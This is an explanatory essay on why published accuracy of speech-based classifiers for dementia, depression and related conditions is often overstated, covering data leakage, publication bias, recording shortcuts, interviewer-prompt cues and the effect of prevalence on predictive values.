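| Test data older than the training data | A model meant to forecast decline learns from recordings made after those in the test |
| Dependence between training and test cases | Different recordings of the same speaker appear in both |
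| Unrepresentative test cases | The test leaves out borderline patients, but the paper makes claims about all patients |

The ADReSS organisers ruled out several of these types of leakage by fixing the test set, withholding its labels during the competition and keeping one session per person. Kapoor and Narayanan note that competitions generally have this advantage, while in most scientific work the researcher has the full dataset from the start. The last type does affect ADReSS, because most of its patients are clearly impaired. Many researchers would call that a limit on generalisation rather than leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes the score overstate how well the model would do on the people the claim is about.

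One survey found 22 reviews of errors in 17 fields, from medicine to political science, which identified 294 papers with errors. All 22 reviews reported leakage. The total is a lower bound, since most of the reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. It can't be turned into a rate, because there was no systematic sample of papers to divide it by.

Several papers in leading political science journals claimed that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every paper that made this claim. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not substantially outperform logistic regression.

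### Twenty-five studies of depression and voice

Speech data are particularly prone to one type of leakage, in which the same speaker appears in both the training and test sets, because researchers often cut long recordings into pieces. In August 2026, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies that had tried to recognise depression from audio, in *The Illusion of Detection*. A systematic review had selected the studies partly for their clear reporting. Twenty used the same dataset of 189 interviews, so any quirk of those interviews could affect most of this literature.

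Sha and colleagues judged that 12 of the 25 studies had leakage or a high risk of it. In about eight, they found the same people in both training and test data, or test data that formed part of the training data. In others the evidence was weaker. For two studies, the only reason they list is that training and validation results looked suspiciously alike.

They also measured the effect of speaker leakage. Everyone in their dataset had read the same short passage aloud, and they cut each recording in half. A simple classifier then labelled each second half according to the five most similar first halves in its training data. When the training data contained no recordings of the test speakers, it found 42% of the people with depression. When the test speakers' own first halves could be in the training data, it found 60%, because it could match a voice to itself. Specificity stayed at 68%. Accuracy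 barely reflected the leak, rising only from 65% to 67%, because depressed people made up about 13% of the sample.

The reported results give less support than expected to leakage as the main explanation for the high scores. In the figures that Sha and colleagues list, the 12 studies suspected of leakage average 82% accuracy and the other 13 average 80%. The two groups show no real difference in combined sensitivity and specificity either. Perhaps some of the other 13 had leaks that weren't evident from their papers, or perhaps something else inflated the scores in both groups.

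The choice of random seed can also raise the score. Sha and colleagues repeated their leak-free experiment with 50 seeds, which also changed how the data were split, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 76%. Only one of the 25 studies had used more than one seed. A researcher who tries several seeds and reports only the best result is picking the luckiest one, and readers of the paper cannot tell.

Sha and colleagues then looked for signs of depression, anxiety and loneliness in a newer dataset of 833 people from five specialist clinics, with no speaker in both the training and test sets and results averaged over many random seeds. They found no reliable evidence of any of the three. For depression, the best of their three conventional classifiers had a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 59%, little better than guessing. A neural network trained on the loneliness data reached about 90% sensitivity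 and specificity on the training speakers but did slightly worse than chance on new ones.

This result is a warning about the depression literature, but it doesn't show that speech carries no useful information. The researchers used a fairly small set of acoustic measurements and did not tune their models. The speakers in the reported neural-network results were reading a set text, so the networks could not use the speakers' choice of words, which classifiers of ADReSS transcripts depend on.

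### How publication selects among studies

Published scores can be too high overall even if every study is flawless. When many groups work separately with small samples, those that happen to get high scores are more likely to write a paper and have it accepted. Large studies have less random error in their scores, so even the luckiest results are close to the true accuracy. If publication favours high scores in this way, reported accuracy should fall as samples get larger, even though more training data normally improves a classifier.

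Berisha and colleagues found that reported accuracy fell as sample size grew in research on speech and dementia. They combined three systematic reviews covering 77 studies, took the best classifier where a paper reported several, and related accuracy to sample size for 59 classifiers. Accuracy fell by four percentage points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the sample size. At the same sample size, classifiers for other forms of cognitive impairment scored nine points lower than those for Alzheimer's disease.

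The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms seem likely, because with them the fitted line for Alzheimer's disease gives 84% for a study of 100 people, whereas base 10 would give 94%. With natural logarithms, the line falls from 90% at 20 people to 74% at 1,000.

Smaller studies also tend to report higher accuracy in other fields. In a survey of 55 studies that used machine learning to recognise autism, Vabalas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. The median study had 80 people.

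These correlations do not prove that selective publication or overfitting is responsible. Larger studies may recruit at several sites, include milder cases or use more varied recordings, which makes the task harder. Accuracy would then fall with sample size even if no score were inflated and every result were published. The brain-scan samples that Flint and colleagues drew avoid this problem because they all came from one collection. Scores varied widely among the small samples, so selecting the best results can raise the reported accuracy.

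### Separating overfitting from publication bias

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to work backwards from published scores to the accuracies that an unbiased literature would have reported. They start from the learning curve, which describes how accuracy grows with the number of people n, and add two distortions. Before anyone decides whether to publish, the measured accuracy is

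A + αn^β + ζ/√n + chance error

The constant A is the limit that accuracy approaches with unlimited data. The term αn^β is negative and shrinks towards zero as n grows. Together, these first two terms form the true learning curve. The third term is the inflation from overfitting to the test data, and ζ sets its size. The chance error has a standard deviation of c/√n, where c is another constant to estimate. A team then publishes only if its result exceeds some threshold.

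In one of their simulated problems, Saidi and colleagues use A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.5. The table applies the formula to these values. For simplicity, it uses a fixed publication threshold of 80%, whereas theirs falls as samples grow.

| | 20 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average accuracy | 65% | 74% | 77% |
| Average with overfitting | 75% | 79% | 79% |
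| Average of published results | 87% | 84% | 81% |

True accuracy rises with sample size, but published accuracy falls. With these values, overfitting alone would only flatten the learning curve, so the fall depends on the publication threshold.

Saidi and colleagues estimate the true curve from real papers by finding the parameters that best reproduce both the average and the spread of the published scores. The spread helps because a publication threshold removes the lower scores and leaves the rest more tightly bunched. They take the threshold from the lowest published scores. In a test with simulated teams that chose features using all the data and then hid their poor results, the method recovered the true curve closely.

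The paper then applies its method to published reviews. The 2024 preprint lists the estimated limits for seven tasks, each a comparison of patients with healthy people, and the published version compares three of them with later, larger studies.

| Condition and type of data | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, speech | 79% (75% to 83%) | |
| Other cognitive impairment, speech | 76% (71% to 86%) | |
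| Alzheimer's disease, brain scans | 88% (84% to 96%) | 91%, sample of 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia, brain scans | 73% (70% to 81%) | 80%, sample of 1,100 |
| Autism, brain scans | 87% (80% to 93%) | 75%, sample of 1,026 |
| Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, brain scans | 59% (50% to 68%) | |
| Autism, several types of data | 72% (65% to 77%) | |

The results of two of the three large studies fall inside the intervals, one of them only just. The large autism study's result was lower than predicted. Saidi and colleagues suggest that its model could be improved, but the correction may equally have removed only part of the inflation. The 87% estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 72% from several types of data.

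The 79% for speech is the most relevant figure here. It is the average for classifiers in a literature that ends in 2020, when few groups had yet fine-tuned language models for this task, and individual classifiers can exceed it. The BERT model's 83% is at the upper end of the interval, and 79% is well inside the model's own margin of error of 70% to 91%. The two figures are compatible, so the estimate gives no strong reason to believe that BERT's score is inflated.

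Saidi and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has limits. Real publication decisions do not follow a sharp threshold, so the researchers discard the lowest-scoring studies as outliers to make the data fit. The overfitting term shrinks with sample size, which is correct when the cause is repeated use of a test set, but the error from some leaks does not shrink. If the inputs include a stand-in for the diagnosis, a study of 10,000 people will be as wrong as a study of 100.

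### Why large benchmarks have held up better

Good evidence shows that reusing a test set does little harm, but it comes from much larger test sets. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image collections on which researchers had competed for years, copying the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on ImageNet, the larger collection, dropped by 11 to 14 points. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, whereas the newest models should have lost the most if years of competition had fitted them to the old test set. The researchers attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

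Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their score on one part of the test data each time they submit, while the organisers keep another part for the final ranking. In most competitions, scores on the two parts agreed well.

Selection inflates scores less on large test sets, which explains much of this. The smaller image collection, CIFAR-10, has 10,000 test images. Choosing the best of twenty independent systems, each with a true accuracy of 80%, would add less than one point to the score there, compared with about ten on 48 cases. Saidi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the error from reuse grows as √(t/n), where t is the number of times researchers use the test set and n is its size. The formula doesn't give the actual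 size of the error, but it implies that, for the same number of uses, the potential error is about 14 times as large on 48 cases as on 10,000.

Progress on image benchmarks was also large compared with the noise, so the model with the highest score was usually the best one. On ADReSS, classifying two more people correctly raises a method's score by four points, which is less than one standard error.

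Some of the reasons for the good results on large benchmarks also apply to ADReSS. Systems built on the same language models make similar errors, which reduces the winner's advantage, and the competition limited how often teams could submit. But groups have kept publishing results for the same 48 people since 2020, and each new group can start from the published approaches that did well on them. The large benchmarks therefore offer only limited reassurance about the highest ADReSS scores.

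### Test cases in a language model's training data

Test cases can also appear in a language model's training text, which researchers call contamination. If that text included ADReSS transcripts along with their diagnoses, a classifier built from the model might reproduce memorised diagnoses instead of inferring them from the transcripts. The risk is negligible for BERT, which Google trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. It is harder to judge for recent commercial models, because developers rarely publish full lists of their training data.

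DementiaBank releases its clinical recordings and transcripts only to approved members, so a program that collects public web pages should not find them. Copies can still get out, because papers print sample descriptions and a researcher may upload data by mistake along with code. Someone who pastes a transcript into a commercial chat service also gives a copy to the company, which may train on it if the terms allow. Any of these copies could include the correct label, since a paper normally says whether its example comes from a patient, and transcript files in the parent collection state the diagnosis at the top.

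Wang and colleagues' zero-shot score of 52.1% is mildly reassuring, because a model that had memorised the ADReSS diagnoses and could retrieve them would have scored much higher. However, the result applies to only one model and one prompt, and a different prompt or some fine-tuning might reveal memorisation that this prompt did not.

A researcher can check for contamination more directly by giving a model the first half of a transcript and asking it to continue. If the model reproduces the second half word for word, that is strong evidence of contamination, because people describe the picture in too many different ways for a guess to match. It proves little if the model fails, since it may retain the diagnosis without the exact words. Recordings made after the model's training ended are a safer test, and running the model on the researcher's own computers keeps those recordings out of the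 next model's training data.

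## Checking whether the classifier learned the recording instead of the condition

An untouched test set guards against lucky choices and leakage, but not against shortcuts. Suppose the patients were recorded in a noisier room than the healthy speakers. The noise separates the two groups in the test recordings just as well as in the training recordings, so a classifier that has learned only the noise will get a high score. It will fail in a clinic where everyone is recorded in the same room.

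Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) mention a breast cancer competition whose organisers had left patient ID numbers in the data. These numbers were highly correlated with malignancy.

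### Why matching on age and gender doesn't remove shortcuts

Shortcuts arise when researchers record, interview or recruit patients differently from healthy people, often for innocent reasons. A memory clinic might record patients during appointments and invite healthy volunteers a year later, when it has a better microphone. If the clinic plans to transcribe the recordings by hand, it has little reason to worry about these differences.

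Matching participants by age and gender does not change how they were recorded. ADReSSo, the 2021 successor to ADReSS, is also balanced by age and gender. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) tested whether the diagnosis can be predicted from its recordings without any speech. The researchers used software to find the stretches where nobody was talking and trained a small neural network on those alone. The network's average AUC over 50 random seeds was 0.66.

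File compression is part of the explanation. Of the 77 healthy speakers' files, 16 had a constant bit rate (the amount of data stored per second of sound). All the other files, including every patient's, had a variable one. The two kinds of file have different levels of background hiss. A rule that called those 16 people healthy and everyone else a patient would have an AUC of about 0.60, so bit rate could account for only part of the 0.66. The hiss differed most reliably at high frequencies that the researchers had removed before training, so the network must have used a fainter difference at lower frequencies or something else.

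The same test on a small set of Spanish speakers from Chile, with similar ages and equal proportions of men in both groups, gave an AUC of 0.75. The clinic had recorded 16 of the 21 patients at the lowest sampling rate, but only 2 of the 18 healthy people. Converting every file to that rate did not solve the problem, probably because the devices also differed in other ways.

### Silence in the original Pitt recordings

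The largest known shortcut of this kind is in the Pitt corpus, the collection from which the organisers drew ADReSS. Liu and colleagues noticed that classifiers using its original sound files had reached accuracies as high as 94%, while those using the cleaned-up ADReSS files stayed below 80%. They ran three experiments to find out why, each time fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0, a neural network pretrained on unlabelled speech. They kept one recording per person and compared the results with those for Mandarin speakers from a Shanghai hospital who had described the same picture.

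In the first experiment, the network's input was the first 35 seconds of each recording. Its cross-validated accuracy was 97.2% on the original Pitt files, 80.7% on ADReSS and 81.0% on the Mandarin recordings. The 16.5-point gap between Pitt and ADReSS was suspicious because ADReSS consists of Pitt recordings.

In the second experiment, they trained the network only on the participants' speech and then tested it on the interviewers' speech. An interviewer doesn't have the participant's disease, so the network should have done little better than guessing. It identified the participant's group 83.1% of the time on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin data. This is strong evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what. The network may have picked up on interviewers speaking differently to people who are struggling. The paper also doesn't make clear whether any of the interviewer clips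 came from sessions used in training. If some did, the network could have recognised the session.

In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues trained only on silence. They joined the silent stretches of each recording and used the first 35 seconds of the joined audio. Accuracy on the Pitt silences was 98.9%.

| Accuracy of wav2vec 2.0 | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
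| Original Pitt | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt after noise removal | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | | 61.3% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin after noise removal | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% |

Background noise explains the high score on Pitt silence much better than real signs of the disease do. Removing steady noise and evening out the volume cut that score from 98.9% to 63.1%. The same processing hardly changed the Mandarin results, so it doesn't seem to destroy the information that a classifier needs. Patients do pause more, but the classifier couldn't use the total amount of silence because every input was 35 seconds long. It might still have inferred the length of the pauses from the number of joins, but the Mandarin silences also had joins and gave only 57.3%, though from just 65 recordings.

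The 56.7% for ADReSS silence is about 85 of 150 recordings, with a Wilson interval of 49% to 64%, which is consistent with either no shortcut or a modest one. For ADReSSo, the 61.3% is probably above chance, in line with the AUC of 0.66 from the other study. In that study, noise removal did not consistently help and sometimes made the silences easier to classify. Cleaning may also weaken generalisation, since Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* that models trained on cleaned versions of Pitt often do worse on a separate corpus.

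These results come from audio, and don't by themselves show that classifiers that read transcripts have the same problem. The fine-tuned BERT model's 83% comes from hand-made transcripts, which contain no hiss. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets* recommends transcripts as a way to keep using badly controlled recordings. Automatic transcripts are less safe, because transcription software makes more mistakes on poor recordings, and those mistakes can carry information about the microphone into the text.

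Evidence from other conditions is weaker than it first appears. *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) reports silence-only tests on five speech datasets, in which silence often did about as well as the full recording. For depression, silence gave a weighted F1 (an average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) of 0.66 to 0.74. But always answering "not depressed" would give about 0.66 on that dataset, and the paper reports no such baseline. For dysarthria, a speech disorder, silence gave 0.82 to 0.90, but the dataset has only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set. The most convincing result comes from recordings of people who stutter, where silence predicted the place of recording with a score of up to 0.89. If patients and healthy people had been recorded in different places, the same information would have predicted the diagnosis.

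### Interviewers' questions in depression detection

Text has its own version of this problem. DAIC-WOZ contains 189 interviews in English, and most of the depression studies that Sha and colleagues re-examined used these interviews. An animated character called Ellie asks the questions, while a person in another room chooses what she says from 191 fixed prompts. The labels come from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on depressive symptoms. The dataset has 107 interviews for training, 35 for development (validation) and 47 for testing.

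Some researchers give their classifiers only the participant's words. Others include Ellie's, and their published scores tend to be higher. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (*DAIC-WOZ*, 2024) suspected that Ellie's prompts themselves reveal the label. They trained two kinds of model, each in one version trained only on the participant's words and another trained only on Ellie's. The first kind was a transformer related to BERT that can take long documents. The second was a graph network, which links words to the interviews they appear in and learns how strongly each word points to depression.

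The table gives their results on the 35 development interviews. The published figure is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and the counts are reconstructed from those scores.

| | Participant's words only | Ellie's prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.72 (26 of 35 correct) | 0.84 (30 of 35) |
| Graph network | 0.85 (30 of 35) | 0.88 (31 of 35) |

A classifier that always answered "not depressed" would get 23 right. The prompts therefore contain a lot of information about the label, but the claim that they are more informative than the answers is based on four interviews for one model and one for the other.

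The graph network also showed which prompts mattered. Most of the words it associated with depression came from one part of the second half of the interview, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. A transformer trained on only the second half of her prompts did as well as one trained on all of them (0.84), while one trained on only the first half scored 0.60. Many participants may hear the question "have you been diagnosed with depression?", but only those who answer yes then hear "how long ago were you diagnosed?" A model can therefore infer the answer from Ellie's follow-up question without seeing anything the participant said.

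Burdisso and colleagues tuned their models on the same 35 interviews, trying 100 combinations of settings for each, so these scores are too high. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and added two datasets. E-DAIC is an enlarged version of DAIC-WOZ with 275 interviews. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom had been diagnosed with depression by a clinician. Its makers matched the groups by gender, age and education, and told the interviewers to say as little as possible.

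| Average F1 on development data | Transformer, participant / interviewer | Graph network, participant / interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.74 |
| ANDROIDS (five-fold cross-validation) | 0.79 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.97 |

Watawana and colleagues then ran the chosen models on the official test sets, where the results were less clear. On the 47 DAIC-WOZ test interviews, the graph network scored 0.62 from the prompts and 0.59 from the answers, while the transformer did better with the answers (0.68) than with the prompts (0.53). On the E-DAIC test set, the transformer scored 0.56 from the prompts and 0.40 from the answers, but a program that always answered "not depressed" would also score about 0.40. They conclude that the bias persists on unseen data. It may well, but the DAIC-WOZ test results support a much weaker effect than the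 development results did. The graph network's fall from 0.85 to 0.59 on participants' words also shows how far a score can drop on cases that were not used for tuning.

The ANDROIDS result is the most striking because the interviewer's speech predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly, even though the interviewer says very little and the sample was carefully matched. The graph network relied on questions about family, work and the past week. However, ANDROIDS comes without transcripts, so Watawana and colleagues extracted the audio between the participant's turns and transcribed it automatically. They did the same for E-DAIC, where one of their printed examples attributes "Thanks for watching!" to the interviewer in the middle of the participant's answer to a question about coping. Speech recognition software is known to produce phrases like this from silence or noise. Transcription errors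 that depend on how the recordings sound, rather than the interviewers' questions, could therefore account for some of the 0.98.

### Whether the questions are legitimate context

Researchers who include the interviewer's words argue that they help a model to interpret the answers, since "Yes, I have" means nothing without the question. Recent systems still include the interviewer's words. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) scores individual symptoms and cites question-and-answer pairs as evidence, and *Predicting Depression in Screening Interviews from Interactive Multi-Theme Collaboration* (2025) organises the dialogue by theme. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) instead accepts the criticism and calls for models based on what participants do and say.

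The questions do help clarify the answers, but they must also carry information of their own, because a model that saw only the questions performed far above chance on the development data. The best evidence that questions and answers complement each other is also weak. When Burdisso and colleagues labelled a participant depressed only if both graph networks agreed, the score rose to 0.90, a record for text-only models on this dataset. This combined model classified 32 interviews correctly, compared with 31 for the model that used only the questions.

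A follow-up question is real evidence of depression, because people with a past diagnosis are more likely to be depressed now. But a clinic can ask about past diagnoses without a classifier. A screening tool is most useful for people who haven't been diagnosed yet, and they would never trigger the follow-up questions.

A prompts-only model shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given both sides of the conversation uses it. To test that, a researcher could delete the follow-up questions, keep the ones every participant hears, and measure how much the score falls. The researcher could also keep a participant's answers but replace the follow-up questions with those put to someone in the other group. A changed prediction would suggest that the model relies on the interviewer's questions, though the prediction might also change because the dialogue no longer makes sense.

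The same issue could affect dementia transcripts. The Pitt transcripts include the interviewer's turns, and an interviewer may well encourage a patient who has gone quiet. Anyone judging a transcript classifier should check whether its input included those turns.

### Controls to ask for

Researchers can find most of these problems by training a second classifier on data that should not reveal the condition. The second classifier should use the same people, split and kind of model as the main one.

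| Control | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels: reassign the diagnoses at random and repeat the whole procedure | Leakage, and features chosen on the test cases | All shortcuts |
| Metadata only: use age, gender, education, site, date or file format | Differences in who took part, and where or when | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Length only: use the word count or duration | Dependence on how much people said | Whether the disease or the procedure made the difference |
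| Silence only | Noise, microphones and file compression | Differences audible only during speech, and everything in a transcript |
| Interviewer only | Questions that depend on the participant's state | Cues in the participant's own side of the recording |
| Error rates by subgroup | Reliance on age, gender, accent or site | Shortcuts that are equally common in every subgroup |

Shuffling labels breaks the link between the diagnosis and everything else, including background noise, so a classifier that relies entirely on noise will fall to chance accuracy and pass the control. If there are several recordings per person, the researcher must give all of one person's recordings the same new label. Otherwise, recognising voices won't help a model predict the shuffled labels, and the control won't reveal speakers who appear in both the training and test sets.

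*Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Purkayastha, 2026) shows the value of a metadata-only model. It audited the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, the collection of 833 people in which Sha and colleagues had found no reliable signs of depression. The people with Parkinson's disease were 72 years old on average, and the healthy people 45. A neural network with 86 million parameters detected the disease from voice recordings with an AUC of 0.843, while a simple model given only each person's age had an AUC of 0.875. Students at a summer school, with no experience in the field, had spotted the age problem within hours.

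Purkayastha then looked only at people aged 60 to 80. The AUC from age fell to 0.57, near chance, while the AUC from voice was still 0.79. But all 62 Canadians in the comparison had Parkinson's disease, so any trace of a Canadian clinic in the sound could still reveal the diagnosis. Among Americans aged 60 to 80, the AUC from voice was 0.73. The recordings seem to contain some information about the disease, but less than the original figure suggested. For dementia, the same restrictions left only two patients, too few to separate the effect of the disease from that of the country.

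ADReSS would pass a control based on age and gender, because the organisers matched on both. A metadata model would therefore need to include education and, if DementiaBank can supply them, the date and format of each recording. A length-only model would probably do a little better than chance, since patients' descriptions are slightly shorter on average. This wouldn't be a serious problem, because saying less may be a symptom, but it would be useful to know how close word count alone comes to BERT's 83%.

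Controls have margins of error too. On 48 test cases, a model with no information will usually score between 36% and 64%, so a silence-only score of 60% could be chance, and even a score of 50% doesn't rule out a shortcut. Cross-validating the control on all 156 people would narrow the range. Even then, a convincing result at chance level would show only that this particular model found no shortcut. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* warns that differences between microphones may be more noticeable during speech than in the silences.

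Error rates by subgroup test the main classifier directly, so they can show whether it relies on a cue, not just whether the cue exists. Goria, Polle and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Confounding Biases*, warn that overall scores can exaggerate how well a model works when age, sex or accent differs between the groups, and propose a simple benchmark model to estimate the exaggeration. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are over 70, but only 20 of 100 healthy people are, and that a classifier flags everyone over 70. Its overall sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, but sensitivity is 100% and specificity zero among the over-70s, while sensitivity is zero and specificity 100% among younger people.

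Accuracy would be 80% in both age groups, so a paper that reports only accuracy by subgroup would not reveal the problem. Readers need the sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup. On the ADReSS test set, these estimates would be very rough because it contains only 11 men with the disease, so classifying one of them differently changes the sensitivity for men by nine percentage points.

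## From equal classes to the real patient population

A classifier that relies only on real signs of disease can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the disease is rare. Of the 22 people the fine-tuned BERT model flagged in the ADReSS test set, 19 had Alzheimer's disease, but half of the people tested had the disease. Where it is rarer, a group of the same size contains more healthy people to flag by mistake and fewer patients to flag correctly.

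### Predictive values and prevalence

The positive predictive value follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Call the prevalence π. The share of all people who are ill and flagged is sensitivity × π, and the share who are healthy and flagged is (1 − specificity) × (1 − π). Everyone who is flagged belongs to one of these groups, so

positive predictive value = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

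Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person flagged by the model is ill. Suppose a clinic runs the BERT model on 1,000 people, of whom 5% have the disease. With a sensitivity of 19/24, the model flags about 40 of the 50 people with the disease. With a specificity of 21/24, it also flags about 119 of the 950 healthy people. Only about 40 of the 159 flagged people, or 25%, are ill.

| Prevalence | Flagged people who are ill | Cleared people who are ill | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of calling everyone healthy |
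|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 19% | 83% | 50% |
| 10% | 41% | 2.6% | 87% | 90% |
| 5% | 25% | 1.2% | 87% | 95% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.2% | 87% | 99% |

The right prevalence depends on who takes the test, because it is higher among people referred to a memory clinic by a doctor than among volunteers. For *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) recruited 720 people through a British online platform, almost none of them from clinics. Of the 580 with a stated diagnosis, 25 (4%) had dementia.

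A classifier with a predictive value of 25% can still be useful. A flag raises a person's estimated risk from 5% to 25%, and an all-clear lowers it to about 1%. That could be enough to decide who gets a fuller examination, but not nearly enough for a diagnosis.

Accuracy is a poor guide at low prevalence. At 5% prevalence, the classifier classifies 87% of people correctly, while a program that called everyone healthy would classify 95% correctly and find no patients. The classifier is more accurate than that program only when prevalence is above about 14%, which is also when most of its flags are correct.

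F1 depends on prevalence too. At 5% prevalence, the same BERT model's F1 would be 0.38, down from 0.83 on the benchmark. When most cases in a benchmark are positive, even a poor classifier can get a high F1. For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, and a psychiatrist put 335 of them in the two most severe of four categories. OpenAI's moderation software separated these from the rest with an F1 of 0.86, but calling every post severe would have given 0.79. The researchers had deliberately looked for posts at under-represented levels of severity, and they warn against using the resulting mix to predict how many alerts a platform would get or how many would be correct.

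### How much depends on three false alarms

The specificity used to calculate the 25% figure has a 95% interval of 69% to 96%. At 5% prevalence, varying specificity alone across this interval changes the positive predictive value from about 12% to 49%. The interval for sensitivity is just as wide, but varying sensitivity across it only changes the predictive value from 20% to 28%, because most of the flagged people are healthy.

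If the model had flagged one healthy person instead of three, the predictive value at 5% prevalence would be 50%. The other fine-tuned BERT model with 40 correct answers, which correctly classified 21 patients and 19 healthy people, would have a predictive value of 18%. Two classifiers with the same accuracy on a balanced benchmark can therefore produce quite different numbers of false alarms in use.

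### Why sensitivity and specificity also change

So far the calculation has kept sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changed. In practice, both depend on which ill and healthy people take the test. This is called the spectrum effect.

In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain the spectrum effect with a simple model. Each person has a true value on some scale, such as blood sugar, and counts as ill above a cut-off. The test measures this value with some error. The error rarely matters for people far from the cut-off, but it often puts people near the cut-off on the wrong side. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many of the people tested are near the cut-off.

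They simulated two populations in which 20% of people were ill. In the first, values followed a single bell curve, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, ill and healthy people formed two separate humps with few people in between, and sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. Studies can produce this second pattern by recruiting patients from a hospital and healthy people from the community. ADReSS probably resembles it, since the patients and healthy speakers in its test set differ by about nine points on the MMSE.

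The effect on predictive values can be large. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in a practice where 10% of patients with symptoms have one. One study compared hospital patients who had infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In the doctor's practice, those figures would give a positive predictive value of 78%. Another study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would give a positive predictive value of only 50%. Adjusting the first study's results for prevalence would not have revealed this difference.

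Usher-Smith and colleagues expect a test developed where a disease is common to have lower sensitivity but higher specificity where it is rare. Their argument concerns tests developed on people already suspected of having the disease, many of whom have symptoms even if they turn out not to have it. ADReSS has a high prevalence only because its organisers selected equal groups, and its healthy speakers are clearly healthy, so the argument gives little reason to expect the BERT model's specificity to rise outside the benchmark. A clinic's patients, with or without the disease, are likely to be harder to classify.

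*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out that specificity depends on which other conditions people without the disease have. Depression is a problem here because it is hard to tell from early dementia, according to *Discrimination of mild cognitive impairment based on involuntary changes* (2023). Suppose that a fifth of a clinic's patients without dementia have depression, and that the classifier correctly rules out dementia in only 60% of them. Suppose also that half of the patients with dementia have a mild form, and that the classifier detects only 50% of those cases. If it performs as well on everyone else as it did on ADReSS, its specificity falls to 82% and its sensitivity to 65%. At 5% prevalence, the positive predictive value is then 16% instead of 25%. These error rates are invented, but they show that two fairly ordinary changes in the patient mix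 can remove a third of the predictive value.

### Mild cognitive impairment

The best evidence on milder cases comes from *Automated Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia from Voice Recordings* (Amini, Hao and colleagues, 2022), which compares them with clear dementia. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that is not severe enough to count as dementia. The study used recordings of 1,084 people taking memory and language tests, which lasted 45 to 90 minutes, as part of the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American health study. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers trained classifiers for three comparisons, using the participants' words and details such as age and sex.

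| Comparison | Best AUC | Best AUC without the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition against dementia | 0.926 | 0.781 |
| Normal cognition or MCI against dementia | 0.880 | 0.723 |
| Normal cognition against MCI | 0.744 | 0.672 |

Telling MCI from normal cognition was much harder than recognising dementia, and the transcripts added much less to the result. Short speech samples can't explain the difference, since these interviews were far longer than a Cookie Theft description. Adding people with MCI to the comparison group also made the patients with dementia harder to pick out (middle row), which matters for a clinic that wants to find dementia only.

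Other results for MCI look better. A review of 54 studies by Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood (2025), *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, gives a pooled sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 77%, not far below the BERT model's figures for Alzheimer's disease. But many of the studies were small, and several included fewer than 20 people with MCI. The review also found no variation between studies beyond chance and no sign of publication bias, which is hard to believe when individual sensitivities range from 44% to 89%. It calculated standard errors from sample size alone, and these were probably too large for its tests to detect either problem.

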